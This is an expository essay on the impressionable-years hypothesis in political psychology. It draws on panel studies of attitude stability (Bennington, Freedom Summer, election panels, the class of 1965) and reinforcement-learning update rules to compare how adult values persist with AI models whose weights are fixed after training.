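# Do adult values stop changing? The impressionable-years hypothesis and the comparison with trained AI systems

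## The question and the impressionable-years hypothesis

The impressionable-years hypothesis in political psychology holds that people's social and political attitudes are open to change in late adolescence and early adulthood, and that this openness then drops sharply and stays low. Scholars have mostly used it to explain why generations differ in their politics. It also bears on whether humans and trained AI systems come to care about things, and go on caring, in the same way.

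Throughout life, a person's brain produces reward signals, the internal responses that mark an experience as good or bad. If helping a friend still feels good at sixty, that signal reinforces what the person learned about kindness at six. A deployed language model gets no such reinforcement. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes the life cycle of today's models as "Train → Freeze → Evaluate → Deploy". Developers adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) during training, then fix them, test the model and release it. Conversations with users don't change the weights. Such a model is a trained-then-deployed system, even if it can look up earlier chats or its developers replace it with a retrained version every few months.

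The other side replies that adult values settle early too. If a woman of fifty still relies on what she learned by twenty-five, she looks rather like an AI system that was trained and then deployed, and the contrast is weaker than it seemed. Whether the reply works depends on why her views have stayed the same. She may have stopped learning, or she may still be learning much the same things every year from her marriage, job and friends. Both explanations predict that her views at fifty will be the same as they were at thirty.

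### Byrnes's two stories

Steven Byrnes, described in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* as a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has worked out the reward side of this in the most detail. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which starts more or less blank and learns from experience, and a steering subsystem, which is mostly hardwired and supplies the goals and rewards. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, he argues that all human desires, including the desire for compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from that built-in reward function. This kind of claim about the brain is contested, but it raises the question of whether caring, if it comes from reward, keeps coming from reward after childhood.

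Byrnes takes up that question in *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*. RL is reinforcement learning, or adjusting behaviour in response to reward, and "within-lifetime" refers to what one person learns over a life, as opposed to what evolution did beforehand. He describes two accounts of this learning. In "RL with continuous learning", people settle into whatever patterns of thought and behaviour best suit their internal reward function around the people they are currently with. They learn one set of patterns around their parents, another around their friends, and others as adults in society. In "RL learn-then-get-stuck", children learn some patterns and keep them for life no matter what.

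He favours continuous learning, for what he says are empirical reasons. Adult personality is significantly predictable from genes and mostly independent of how parents raised the child, at least outside cases of abuse and neglect. Parenting style does seem to affect what children believe and do, but as he recalls the research, the effects fade once they grow up. Whole cultures shift as well. Americans went from overwhelming opposition to gay marriage to almost none (he overstates the change), and nearly everybody took up cellphones. He describes the way adults keep learning as "shaking the jar". People move house, change jobs, fall in love and meet new people, and in doing so they try out ways of thinking that were hidden from them as children or that somebody had made unappealing. He allows that some patterns last from childhood, including regional accents and some phobias.

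Both kinds of evidence suggest that people don't get stuck in childhood, but as it stands, neither is evidence against their getting stuck at twenty-five. Parental influence might fade during the first few years away from home, which fall within the impressionable years. A country can also change its mind without any adult doing so, if the old die and the young think differently. Twin and adoption research bears on heritability, and decades of polling on same-sex marriage bear on culture shifts, but the bare facts that Byrnes cites fit his story and the impressionable-years hypothesis about equally well.

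### Mannheim and the rival hypotheses

The hypothesis is much older than the comparison with AI. The sociologist Karl Mannheim published an essay on the problem of generations in 1928, available in English in Mannheim (1952). He imagined a society in which one generation lived forever and no other followed. He thought its members would have to learn to forget, because there would be no newcomers to see the inherited culture afresh, as young people do in real societies. Members of a generation experience the same events at the same stage of life, and their early impressions form a natural view of the world through which they interpret later experience. On this account, even people who spend the rest of their lives rejecting the outlook of their youth are still shaped by it.

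Mannheim dated the start of real questioning to about seventeen. As a sign that a person's foundations had set, he cited the linguist Antoine Meillet's view that spoken language and dialect stop changing after twenty-five. Byrnes treats accent as an exception, whereas Mannheim takes it as an indication of how deep the early layer of experience goes. Much of the later dispute is about whether values become fixed as accents do. Mannheim still thought adults could change. In his view, an emigrant, or a peasant who moves to town, undergoes a striking change of outlook, though a less thorough one than a child would undergo in the same place.

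Systematic research on political socialisation, the process by which people acquire lasting orientations towards politics, began in the 1950s. According to the history in *Political Socialisation and the Making of Citizens* (Neundorf and Smets, 2016), early researchers studied young children because they assumed that the earliest lessons matter most and last unchanged into adulthood. In the 1970s, other researchers found that people revise their childhood political ideas and that earlier work had overestimated how long those ideas last. By the mid-1980s, the more plausible view was that political orientations are open to change in youth and persist afterwards, with small but noticeable changes in later life.

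Neundorf and Smets use a bookshelf as an analogy for why the open period closes. A person starts life with an empty shelf of limited length, and family, school and events fill it with information about politics. Once the shelf is full, a new book can go up only if an old one comes down, so most new books end up on the floor. On this picture, adults still receive new information but take less of it into their settled views.

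Krosnick and Alwin (1989), in *Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change*, gave the definitions that most later work uses. Under the impressionable-years hypothesis, people are very open to attitude change in late adolescence and early adulthood, but their openness drops "precipitously" immediately after and remains low. Under the increasing-persistence hypothesis, people become gradually more resistant throughout their lives, so they are less open at forty than at thirty, and less open still at sixty. A third main position, the lifelong-openness hypothesis, holds that people stay about equally open at every age.

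Penny Visser and Jon Krosnick collected the reasons behind these curves in *Development of Attitude Strength Over the Life Cycle* (1998). The case for a special window is that young adults vote for the first time, may join the military or start full-time work, and meet political institutions they have had little reason to think about before. The case for gradual hardening is that relevant experiences accumulate, each making the attitude a little firmer, while people become more embedded in networks of others who share their views. Visser and Krosnick add the life-stages hypothesis, on which openness returns in old age as friends die, social roles change again and people become less able to argue back. Their terms differ from the usual ones and can mislead. They call the flat line "perpetual susceptibility" and use "lifelong openness" for the weaker claim that people remain at least somewhat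 open throughout life, which allows for a steep fall after twenty-five as long as some openness remains.

Researchers have not agreed on when the impressionable years begin and end. The traditional range is 17 to 25. Among the estimates that Neundorf and Smets review, one has political events mattering most at 18 and 19, another puts peak sensitivity between 7 and 17, and a third puts it between 14 and 24, with separate high points at 15–16 and 21–22. They concede that the field lacks a clear definition. This is a weakness because it makes the hypothesis hard to refute. A defender can treat a change of mind at thirty as the end of a late impressionable period.

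### What the studies measure

Researchers have tested these ideas on attitudes, basic values and personality traits. *Attitude Strength, Attitude Stability, and the Effects of Analyzing Reasons*, by Erber, Hodges and Wilson, quotes a textbook definition of an attitude as "an enduring positive or negative feeling about some person, object, or issue". The word "enduring" is somewhat suspect because it builds part of the answer into the definition. A basic value is broader than an attitude. It is an aim such as security, benevolence or power, which people rank by importance, as in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scheme. A personality trait is a habitual manner of feeling and acting, such as being outgoing or anxious. Traits are the furthest of the three from what a person cares about, since someone can stay anxious for life while the things they are anxious about change completely.

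The best evidence on whether adult values change comes from panel studies, in which researchers put the same questions to the same people at several dates. Panel studies can measure two kinds of stability, one in the group's average and the other in how its members rank relative to one another. Suppose five people rate their support for some policy from 0 to 10 when they are thirty, and their answers are 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8. Twenty years later the same people, in the same order, answer 4, 5, 7, 9 and 10. The average has risen from 5 to 7, a mean-level change of two points. Rank-order stability is complete, because everyone has kept their place and the correlation between the two sets of answers is 1. A researcher who reports only the correlation would miss that all five people changed their answers. A researcher who reports only the average can also miss change, because the average stays the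 same if some people move up while others move down by as much.

People misread questions, or pick a 6 on a day when they might have picked a 7, and this measurement error lowers the correlation between interviews even if no one has changed. If 70% of the variation in answers reflects real differences between people (a reliability of 0.7), two interviews with people whose views haven't changed will correlate at about 0.7. The problem is worse for comparisons across ages. As Visser and Krosnick point out, a lower correlation among the young may mean that their attitudes change more, or only that they answer less consistently.

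A third interview helps to separate careless answering from real change, because careless answering lowers the correlation by the same factor however long the gap, while real change accumulates. If reliability is 0.7 and true stability from one interview to the next is 0.9, neighbouring interviews correlate at 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, and the first and third at 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.567. A researcher who knows only those correlations can recover both numbers. Reliability is 0.63 × 0.63 ÷ 0.567 = 0.7, and true stability is 0.63 ÷ 0.7 = 0.9. The method assumes that reliability is constant and that errors at different interviews are unrelated. Krosnick and Alwin applied models of this general family, called structural equation models, to American election panels.

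Even a perfectly measured correlation shows only how much people changed, while the hypotheses are about how open they were to change. Visser and Krosnick raise this objection to most earlier research, including their field's standard method. Stability depends on both susceptibility and opportunity, so young people could change more because they have more experiences that challenge their views, even if older people are just as open to change. *Opening "Openness to Change"*, an article on the political effects of the Watergate scandal, starts from the same problem and asks whether young adults change more because more happens to them or because they give new information more weight.

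Differences between age groups are also hard to interpret because they can have more than one cause. An age effect comes from growing older, a period effect from events that touch everyone at about the same time, and a cohort effect from being born at a particular time. If 25-year-olds in a single survey favour same-sex marriage more than 65-year-olds do, the gap could be an age effect or a cohort effect. Repeating the survey for decades does not fully separate the three effects, because the survey year minus a person's age always equals their birth year, to within a year, so a steady trend can be divided among them in more than one way. Some patterns are still suggestive. Macmillan Learning's *Young Adults' Social-Political Beliefs Differ From Those of Their Elders* notes that over half a century most people, whatever their age, became more accepting of same-sex marriage, which looks like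 a period effect. The national average can also move through cohort replacement, as older generations die and younger ones with different views take their place, even if no individual's opinion changes.

### Changed values and changed beliefs

People can also change an attitude without changing what they care about. In 1996 Visser and Krosnick used a telephone survey of 1,511 American adults in which interviewers described an invasion of one imaginary country by another and asked whether the United States should push the invaders back by force or stay out. The interviewers then asked each respondent whether they would be willing to change their mind if the United Nations recommended the opposite. Forty-six percent said yes. Such a person may care about exactly the same things as before, peace and American interests among them, and simply take the UN's view as information about how best to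 serve them. (She may also value deference to the UN for its own sake, and the question cannot separate the two. Nor did anyone observe an actual change of mind, only a stated willingness.)

Party loyalty has the same ambiguity. Some political scientists treat it as an identity that people acquire early. Others treat it as a running judgement of how well each party governs, which voters revise as the economy rises and falls. On the second view, a voter could switch parties several times in her life while wanting the same things throughout. The spread of cellphones, which Byrnes lists among his culture shifts, need not involve a change of values either, since people already wanted to talk to their friends.

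Byrnes makes a related distinction in a footnote about a woman he calls Carol. He distinguishes whether Carol finds the thought of taking cocaine appealing from whether she expects that taking it will lead to rewards later. Information can quickly change her expectation, but on his theory the appeal of the thought determines whether she takes it.

The comparison with AI depends on whether adults change what they care about, and on what corresponds to caring in a model. A deployed model can use a new fact in its input to answer differently without any change to its weights. Adults would therefore differ from it in the relevant way if what they cared about changed, but not if they only updated their opinions on new facts. Changes in belief and in caring often happen together. A man who opposes same-sex marriage and then gets to know a married gay couple next door may drop a false belief about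 them and start to feel warmly towards them in the same month, and a survey that asks only whether he supports same-sex marriage will record one change.

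## Why stable values may still be open to change

A standard rule from reinforcement learning makes exact the difference between an adult who has stopped learning and one who is still learning from unchanging circumstances:

v(new) = v + a(r − v)

Here v is the value a person currently attaches to something, such as helping a neighbour. The reward r is how good the latest experience of it was. The learning rate a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far one experience moves v towards r. If v is 0.2, the neighbour's gratitude makes r equal to 1, and a is 0.1, the new value is 0.2 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.28.

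The value stays the same if the learning rate, a, is 0, because then no experience can change it. This is the case for a deployed language model with fixed weights. The value also stays the same if r equals v, meaning that each experience is just as good as the person expected. Her value has converged, but an experience that was better or worse than she expected would still change it.

Suppose three people each have 20 experiences worth 0, followed by ten worth 1. All three start with a value of 0. Ann has stopped learning, so her a is 0. Ben gives every experience equal weight, so his a is 1/n, where n is the number of experiences he has had so far. Cleo's a is always 0.1. All three still have a value of 0 after the first 20 experiences, so a researcher who interviewed them only during that period would find identical, stable values. Over the next ten experiences, Ann stays at 0. Ben's value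 rises to the average of all 30 experiences, 10 ÷ 30 ≈ 0.33. Cleo's value moves a tenth of the remaining distance to 1 each time, reaching 0.1, then 0.19, and finally 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

Real experiences vary from day to day, so Cleo's value would wobble a little even in unchanging circumstances. Surveys would probably miss these wobbles because each one shrinks by a tenth with every further experience and is gone by the next interview years later. The three-interview method of separating careless answers from real change would therefore classify them as careless answers.

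### Five explanations

An adult's values may stay the same for at least five reasons. Two involve the learning rate, a. The person may have stopped learning, or each new experience may count for less because so many have accumulated. Three involve the reward, r. Rewards may happen to stay constant, people may choose surroundings that confirm their values, or an inherited reward function may keep pulling their values back. More than one reason can apply, since a person may have both a low learning rate and a settled life.

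Under the strictest form of the impressionable-years hypothesis, the learning rate a falls to 0 at about twenty-five. Krosnick and Alwin's definition requires only that it fall steeply and stay low. In laboratory tasks, at least, adults' learning rates are above 0. *Uncertainty-driven regulation of learning and exploration in adolescents* tested 35 adults and 25 adolescents on an estimation task with sequences of numbers that varied around a hidden average. Both groups lowered their learning rates as the numbers came in, but the adolescents' rates levelled off higher, apparently because they overestimated how changeable the task was. However, *Stochastic decisions support optimal foraging of volatile environments* detected no difference between adolescents' and adults' learning rates, and *Navigating a varying reward environment in childhood and adolescence* cites work in which learning rates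 rise with age. *Expecting the unexpected*, a review of such experiments, describes the findings on age as mixed. Estimating a number is very different from caring about a neighbour, so these tasks don't show how quickly adults' values update, if they update at all.

If learning continues while rewards stay constant, the stability comes from the person's life. In Byrnes's image, nobody is shaking the jar.

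### The running tally

Political scientists developed the most detailed account of the effect of accumulated experience to explain party identification, a person's lasting sense of being a Democrat or a Republican. *Beyond the Running Tally* (Bartels, 2002) cites Morris Fiorina's description of party identification as "a running tally of retrospective evaluations of party promises and performance".

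Achen (1992), in *Social Psychology, Demographic Variables, and Linear Regression*, gave the idea a mathematical form. In his model, the parties give a voter benefits that vary from one term of office to the next around a fixed average, which she doesn't know. Her best guide to future benefits is the average of past ones. A new voter has no past benefits to average, so she starts with a belief taken from her parents. She then updates it on new evidence using Bayes' rule from probability theory, which gives more weight to more precise evidence.

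The result has the same form as the update rule. If the parents' example carries as much weight as k terms of the voter's own experience, her learning rate in her nth term is 1/(k + n). With k = 5, her first term moves her a sixth of the way towards what she experienced, and her fifteenth moves her a twentieth. Meanwhile, her parents' share of her view falls from five-sixths to a quarter. Achen (2002) explains in *Parental Socialization and Rational Party Identification* why she would give her parents' example any weight. Children tend to end up in social positions similar to their parents', so what a party did for the parents is a fair but imperfect guide to what it will do for the child. The child should therefore adopt a weaker version of the parents' loyalty.

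Achen's voter never stops learning, but over time she looks more and more like someone who has stopped. He notes that young voters moved disproportionately towards the party of successful incumbents in the 1930s and again in the 1980s. Malmendier and Nagel (2016), in *Learning from Inflation Experiences*, found a similar pattern in 57 years of survey data on Americans' inflation expectations. Younger people revised their expectations more strongly after an inflation surprise, because recent events made up a larger share of the inflation they had lived through.

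An equal-weight average is the best guide only if the thing it estimates stays fixed. A voter who counts a president from fifty years ago as heavily as the present one will do badly if the parties have changed. *A Generational Model of Political Learning* (Bartels and Jackman, 2013) recounts how Alan Gerber and Donald Green let the underlying average drift in a 1998 model. In a version where it drifts at random, recent experience deserves more weight, and the learning rate falls at first but then levels off above 0. If the variance of the drift in each period is only about a ninetieth of the noise variance, the best learning rate settles at 0.1 for life. So a rational adult in a slightly changeable world should resemble Cleo more than Ben.

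In all of these models, the voter revises a belief about which party will benefit her. The arithmetic applies to values only if the brain averages rewards roughly as voters average evidence, which the voting studies did not test.

### Chosen surroundings and inherited rewards

Adults can also keep r close to v by choosing their surroundings. Many women who became more liberal at Bennington College in the 1930s later chose liberal husbands and friends. Avoidance also keeps values stable. Someone who is bored by a political meeting at nineteen and never goes to another will keep a low opinion of meetings for life, even if a is 0.1, because they have no new experience to correct it. Similarly, a commenter on *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* argues that the range of possible rewards is so large that a person who could in principle reach any part of it might need more than a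 lifetime to get there.

People may even see the same event as confirming their different views. If two voters have the same learning rate and observe the same r, the gap between them must shrink. With a = 0.1, voters at 0 and 1 move to 0.05 and 0.95 if both observe 0.5, and to 0.2 and 1.1 if both observe 2. The gap falls to 0.9 in both cases. Bartels argued from this arithmetic that shared evidence should bring Democrats and Republicans together, and that if their opinions instead rise and fall in parallel, they must be perceiving events differently. He found that Democrats and Republicans answered some plain factual questions differently, such as whether inflation had gone up or down.

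In *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias*, Gerber and Green (1999) took parallel movement as a sign of unbiased learning. Bartels seems to be right to dispute this, since unbiased learning produces parallel movement only if the new evidence is extreme compared with the gap between the groups. But Gerber and Green also suggested that partisans may disagree simply because they want different things. If half the students in a dormitory like Mexican food and half don't, they wrote, mixed reviews of the tacos are no evidence of biased perception.

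Such differences in taste matter a great deal for values. Two students with different inborn tastes will get a different r from the same lunch every time they eat it, however open to change they both are. Byrnes thinks that heritable differences in the reward function are a major reason why adult personalities resemble those of genetic relatives, and twin studies are the usual evidence for this. He also argues that outside pressure competes poorly with such rewards. A parent may praise a child a few times a day, and the praise may not reinforce what the parent intended, whereas a child who enjoys defiant thoughts is rewarded for having them, perhaps 3,000 times a day. Suppose that three in every ten of a person's experiences come from a new environment and are worth 1 each, while the other seven come from her own tastes and are worth 0. With a constant learning rate, her value will settle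 around 0.3, even if the pressure lasts for decades.

### What each explanation predicts

The five explanations give different predictions only when something outside the person changes the rewards. German reunification changed the rewards for millions of East German adults, who could not individually choose whether their institutions changed. Researchers can then check how far people's values moved, whether young people's values moved more, and whether the shift lasted after the pressure ended.

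The worked example can illustrate the effect of age. If two other people weight all experiences equally, as Ben does, the one who has had five experiences worth 0 before the ten worth 1 moves to 10 ÷ 15 = 0.67, compared with Ben's 0.33. The one who has had forty moves to 0.20. With a constant learning rate of 0.1, all three would move to 0.65.

To see whether the change lasts, suppose the rewards then return to 0. After ten more experiences, Ben has fallen from 0.33 to 0.25 and Cleo from 0.65 to 0.23. After thirty, Ben is at 0.17 and Cleo at 0.03, so Ben keeps more of the change even though Cleo's was larger. *Exposure, Experience, and Expertise* (Malmendier, 2021) reports that the effects of past economic experiences are long-lasting but decay as people gather new ones, which fits Ben better than Cleo, though only loosely.

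People who choose their surroundings may return to their old friends and drift back to their old values. But if the pressure changed them enough that they now prefer their new friends, they will stay with them, and those friends will keep rewarding the new values.

| Explanation | How far do adults' values move? | Do the young move more? | Does the change last once the pressure ends? |
|---|---|---|---|
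| Learning has stopped (a = 0) | They stay where they are | Yes, because only people young enough to be learning move | Adults have no change to lose; the young keep theirs if they stop learning before the pressure ends |
| Learning continues but rewards were constant (a = 0.1) | Nearly all the way, given time: 0.65 after ten experiences | No | No: 0.03 is left after thirty experiences of the old kind |
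| Experience has accumulated (a = 1/n) | Part of the way: 0.33 after ten experiences | Yes, and the difference grows gradually with age | Partly: 0.17 is left after thirty experiences of the old kind |
| People choose confirming surroundings | Far if they can't avoid the new circumstances, little if they can | Only if older people can avoid more | Only if people now prefer the new surroundings |
| An inherited reward function pulls people back | Part of the way, then no further: about 0.3 in the example | No | No |

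### Predictions that surveys cannot separate

Several explanations predict that young people will change more than older people, so observing this difference does little to decide between them. Elias Dinas, in *Opening "Openness to Change"*, chose Watergate because the scandal was prominent enough to reach everybody, and he found that young adults were more susceptible to its influence. His result counts against the idea that young people change more only because more happens to them. It doesn't show that older adults were no longer open to change, because people who keep a running tally of their experiences would also react more when young.

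Bartels and Jackman distinguish the impressionable-years hypothesis from a running tally of political events. Under a running tally, an event moves a 40-year-old half as much as a 20-year-old, but by the time a person is 60, events from both ages count equally. Under the impressionable-years hypothesis, as they read it, the events of youth should still weigh more. They tested this on 29,008 white Americans outside the South, whom the American National Election Studies interviewed between 1952 and 2008. They estimated how heavily political events at each age weigh in later party loyalty, with the average weight set at 1. Events at ages 7 to 17 weighed 1.42, events at 19 to 29 only 0.76, and events at 33 to 43 weighed 1.39.

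This fits poorly with a window between 17 and 25, because those years fall mostly in the trough. Party loyalty isn't a pure running tally either, although Bartels and Jackman say that a simple average would predict a 50- or 60-year-old's loyalty fairly well. They doubt that people consciously keep such an average, and think it more likely that early loyalties influence how people see later events. Their estimates are imprecise. They inferred the size of each political event from the same survey answers they were trying to explain. They also had no reliable information about parents, so some of what looks like a child's response to politics may be the parents' response passed on.

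Even an exact measurement of how far people moved would fit several explanations. Ben's move from 0 to 0.33 after ten experiences could also come from a constant learning rate of 0.04, which fits the description "low but not zero". It could also come from someone with Cleo's learning rate of 0.1 if the new experiences were worth only 0.51 to that person.

Age makes this harder. If Ben had 200 experiences behind him, ten new ones would move him by less than 0.05, and few surveys could detect so small a change. Following people after the pressure ends helps to distinguish Ben from Cleo, but not Cleo from a person whose inherited tastes pull her back, because both return to where they started. To distinguish those two, researchers need a change in circumstances that lasts long enough to show whether values keep moving or level off, and a record of the new circumstances that doesn't rely on people's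 stated values.

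## American students and voters followed for decades

American researchers have asked the same people political questions over periods of up to fifty years. The oldest of these studies comes close to the test that the update rule requires. Its subjects moved into a different political environment, and the researchers questioned them again in middle age and in old age.

### Bennington College

In 1934 the social psychologist Theodore Newcomb took a post at Bennington, a new women's college in Vermont. Converse recalls in the biographical memoir *Theodore Mead Newcomb* that Newcomb had joined the Socialist Party in the worst of the Depression and realised only after moving how privileged his students were. Most came from conservative families. He asked every student at the college between 1935 and 1938 to join a study that tracked their political views through their undergraduate years.

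*Political Attitudes over the Life Span* (Alwin, Cohen and Newcomb, 1991) reports that women became more liberal as they went through college, especially on domestic issues, whichever year they had entered. According to student seminar notes on the book, 60% of the women from conservative families stayed Republican, while 90% of those from liberal families stayed liberal.

Newcomb considered whether conservative women had simply dropped out of the college or the study, and decided that this couldn't explain much. A second rival explanation is that young Americans in general were moving towards the Democrats in the 1930s. What ties the change to Bennington is who changed. Converse reports that students who took the largest part in college life, and whose classmates respected them most, changed more than the rest. The college was small and isolated, and its teachers were almost uniformly non-conservative.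 More liberal students were likelier to become leaders, and women counted their more liberal classmates as their closer friends. In terms of the update rule, r had changed. A remark that won approval at the family dinner table now won less than its opposite did. (Some of the influence may have run the other way, if students gained respect because they had taken up the prevailing views.)

These women were mostly between 18 and 22, when every hypothesis about age allows for change, so what happened after they left is more informative. Newcomb went back to them around 1960, when they were in their forties, and found that their views had held. According to Converse, the stability was as clear among the women who had changed at college as among those who had arrived liberal. A third round began in 1984. The grant application, as recorded in the research funding database Grantome, proposed telephone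 interviews with about 400 surviving participants. Newcomb died that December, when the work was in its late stages, and Duane Alwin and Ronald Cohen finished the book.

Newcomb explained the persistence largely by the women's husbands and friends. Those who stayed liberal had tended to marry men and make friends who shared their views, while those who drifted back towards their parents' politics more often had conservative husbands. If marriage to a conservative made these women more conservative, they were still learning after college. But the women chose their husbands, and one who was only half persuaded at graduation may have been both more willing to marry a conservative and likely to drift back whoever she married. Likewise, the husbands and friends of the women who stayed liberal may have sustained the women's views, or may only be a sign of how firm those views already were.

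Doug McAdam had a better comparison group for a similar question. In 1964 civil rights organisations recruited volunteers, most of them students, for Freedom Summer, a dangerous campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. In *The Biographical Consequences of Activism* (1989), McAdam traced 212 applicants who went and 118 who did not. Their application forms showed that the two groups had been similar beforehand on many measures. The volunteers were more politically active afterwards, and the gap then widened. Decades later they were still more active, had lower incomes and had divorced more often. Those who stayed in touch with other volunteers were the most active.

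A single summer at about twenty had effects that lasted for decades, which fits the impressionable-years hypothesis. But the gap between those who went and those who stayed home widened, which doesn't fit the idea that their views were fixed in 1964. It looks more as if the summer led people into jobs, marriages and friendships that reinforced the same views. Those who went may also have been more committed beforehand, which could explain part of the difference.

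### The election panels

Newcomb's students and McAdam's volunteers were all young when they changed, so neither study can show how much a forty-year-old would have changed in their place. To study people of every age, Krosnick and Alwin used the American National Election Studies, whose interviewers questioned one national sample in 1956, 1958 and 1960, a second in 1972, 1974 and 1976, and a third several times during the 1980 presidential campaign. The research plan, described in a second grant record at Grantome, covered party identification, general ideology, attitudes to particular policies and social groups, and whether people felt that government responded to them.

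In their structural equation models, a person's real attitude is not observed directly. Each answer equals the real attitude plus a random error, and the real attitude at one interview depends on the real attitude at the interview before. The researcher then looks for the reliability of the answers and the stability of the attitudes that best reproduce the correlations in the data.

Raw correlations can hide differences between age groups, as an invented example shows. Suppose answers at neighbouring interviews correlate at 0.56 among both the young and the old, so the two groups seem equally steady. Answers at the first and third interviews, however, correlate at 0.45 among the young and 0.52 among the old. The method gives the young a reliability of 0.56 × 0.56 ÷ 0.45 ≈ 0.70 and a stability of 0.56 ÷ 0.70 = 0.80. For the old, it gives a reliability of 0.60 and a stability of 0.93. The young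 answer more reliably but change their minds more, and these differences cancel out in the correlation between neighbouring interviews.

Krosnick and Alwin concluded that their results supported the impressionable-years hypothesis and disconfirmed increasing persistence. Increasing persistence predicts that stability keeps rising after the early twenties, while the impressionable-years hypothesis predicts that it stays level. The oldest respondents, aged 66 to 83, answered less consistently than people in middle age. In the models, this reflected more random error in their answers, with no extra change in attitudes to suggest that openness returns late in life.

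The use of three panels makes it less likely that the instability of young people in 1956 was peculiar to their generation, because a similar pattern appeared sixteen years later. The main weakness is the short span of four years, since small changes compound over an adult life. If true stability is 0.95 over four years, it falls to 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60 over forty, so a group whose views look almost fixed in an election panel could change considerably relative to one another by old age.

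In 1998, Krosnick and Penny Visser measured susceptibility more directly and found it higher in early and late adulthood than in middle age. This is consistent with the election panels, because old people may be easier to persuade than fifty-year-olds but change no more over four years if hardly anybody tries to persuade them.

Two years after their first paper, Alwin and Krosnick returned to the question in *Aging, cohorts, and the stability of sociopolitical orientations over the life span* (1991). Neundorf and Smets cite this article both for lifelong plasticity, the idea that citizens keep updating their preferences as they live through important events, and for the claim that outside influences move the young more easily. These ideas are compatible, because a person whose learning rate falls from 0.1 at twenty to 0.02 at fifty is much less open to change but still learns.

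### The class of 1965

M. Kent Jennings, later joined by Richard Niemi and others, began the longest national study in the spring of 1965. His team interviewed 1,669 high-school seniors in 97 schools and one or both parents of each student. Interviewers returned to the students in 1973, 1982 and 1997, when they were about 26, 35 and 50. In *The Persistence of the Past*, Jennings and Stoker (2001) analysed the 935 students who took part all four times, 56% of the original group. Those who dropped out differed only modestly from those who stayed in their 1965 answers.

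Jennings and Stoker tracked seven attitudes that were measured at every interview, including party identification, trust in government and views on school prayer. All became much more stable after the mid-twenties. The correlation between answers at 26 and 35 was well above that between answers at 18 and 26, and the gain mostly held from 35 to 50. Because that last interval was fifteen years long, compared with eight and nine for the others, its correlations understate how stable the attitudes had become. Jennings and Stoker did not correct the correlations for unreliable answers, but thought doing so would be unlikely to change the pattern.

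The parents' average age went from 54 to 63 between 1973 and 1982, and most of their attitudes were slightly more stable over those years than over the previous eight. On some measures they were much more stable than their children would be between 35 and 50. Jennings and Stoker suggest that the class of 1965 might not have reached peak stability at 50. This fits poorly with Krosnick and Alwin's finding that stability levels off, though the parents' gains were modest and they came from a different generation.

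The parents' views were much less stable than their children's on the women's liberation movement and the legalisation of marijuana. Both issues were new when the class of 1965 came of age, and reached the parents in middle age. Jennings and Stoker think the older generation was trying to fit these issues into identities it already had. The parents' firmness may therefore have been limited to questions they had settled long before.

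The more politically active members of the class also changed more between 18 and 26 than the others did. Jennings and Stoker counted how many of nine kinds of political act, such as campaigning, protesting or writing to an official, each person had performed between 1965 and 1973, and divided the group at the median. Party identification in 1965 and in 1973 correlated at only 0.44 among the more active, against 0.55 among the less active. Over the next nine years the correlation was 0.65 in both groups. On most other attitudes the active group ended up more stable. Their opinions at 26 also predicted their party and ideology at 50 better than the less active group's did, with correlations 50% to 100% higher in all but one case.

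This is hard to reconcile with a window that closes because of age alone. If every brain became less open at about twenty-five, the politically inactive should have settled at about that age too, on whatever views they held. According to Jennings and Stoker, the political views these people held in their mid-twenties "had little bearing on who they were to become at mid-life". How settled their views were seems to have depended on how much politics they had experienced. That is closer to the running tally, in which the learning rate falls with experience. It also fits a window that opens only for people who are exposed to politics, and the study has no measure that distinguishes the two explanations. People who join campaigns may also differ from those who don't in ways that would have made their views firmer anyway.

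### New issues, old parties

Jennings and Stoker also used the election surveys to examine how closely people's opinions on particular issues matched their party. They compared people born between 1944 and 1950, who were roughly the age of the 1965 students, with people born between 1904 and 1932. The issue was government help for minorities, which became a dividing line between the parties in the 1960s. On their scale, 0 means that opinions on the issue are unrelated to party.

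| Born | 1972 | 1982 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1944–1950 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| 1904–1932 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.33 |

Jennings and Stoker emphasise that the younger group gained much more over the whole period, and they attribute this to older people having formed their party loyalties in another political era. But in the first decade the two groups gained about the same, 0.14 and 0.15. People aged 40 to 68 in 1972 brought their party and their view of minority aid into line as fast as people aged 22 to 28. The older group fell behind only after 1982, when its members were at least 50. Each survey questioned different people, and many of the older group had died by 1996, so the later figure may reflect who survived more than any slowdown.

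Attitudes to the armed forces point the other way. Among Americans aged 74 or over in 1996, who had come of age in the 1920s and 1930s, those who felt warmly about the military leaned Democratic. Among people who grew up during and after the Vietnam War, those who felt warmly about it leaned Republican. The old pattern remained in the oldest group even though they had lived with the same parties and the same news as everyone else for thirty years. Unchanging circumstances can't explain that, at least in national politics. They may have stopped learning, or they may have had so much earlier experience that thirty years of contrary news was not enough to outweigh it. Their close friends, who were mostly the same age, may also have kept agreeing with them.

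People can change their beliefs about which party stands for what without changing what they want. In the class of 1965, for example, Democrats were more inclined than Republicans in 1973 and 1982 to want America to keep out of world affairs, but by 1997 Republicans were more inclined to. Jennings and Stoker link the reversal to the end of the Cold War and to isolationist talk among prominent Republicans. Some members may have changed party, and others may have changed their minds about foreign policy, perhaps following politicians they trusted. Both groups could have done so without changing what they hoped foreign policy would achieve.

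The effects of early experience can also take a long time to appear. In *Social Trust and Civic Engagement across Time and Generations* (2004), Jennings and Stoker found that belonging to clubs and teams in high school had little effect on whether members of the class joined organisations as young adults. The effect emerged gradually and was strongest in middle age, when people had settled lives that gave them reasons to join. A study that ended when they were 26 would have missed it. Trust in other people followed a more familiar pattern. Parents passed it on only weakly, and it was unstable in early adulthood but became more stable with age.

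### How much each age counts

In *Opening "Openness to Change"*, Dinas found that young adults reacted more strongly to Watergate than older people did. He connects this with Mannheim's idea that experience forms layers, since a young person has less earlier experience to weigh a scandal against. Watergate also gave people new information about how a Republican president had behaved, so they had good reason to think less of the Republicans even if they valued honesty just as much as before.

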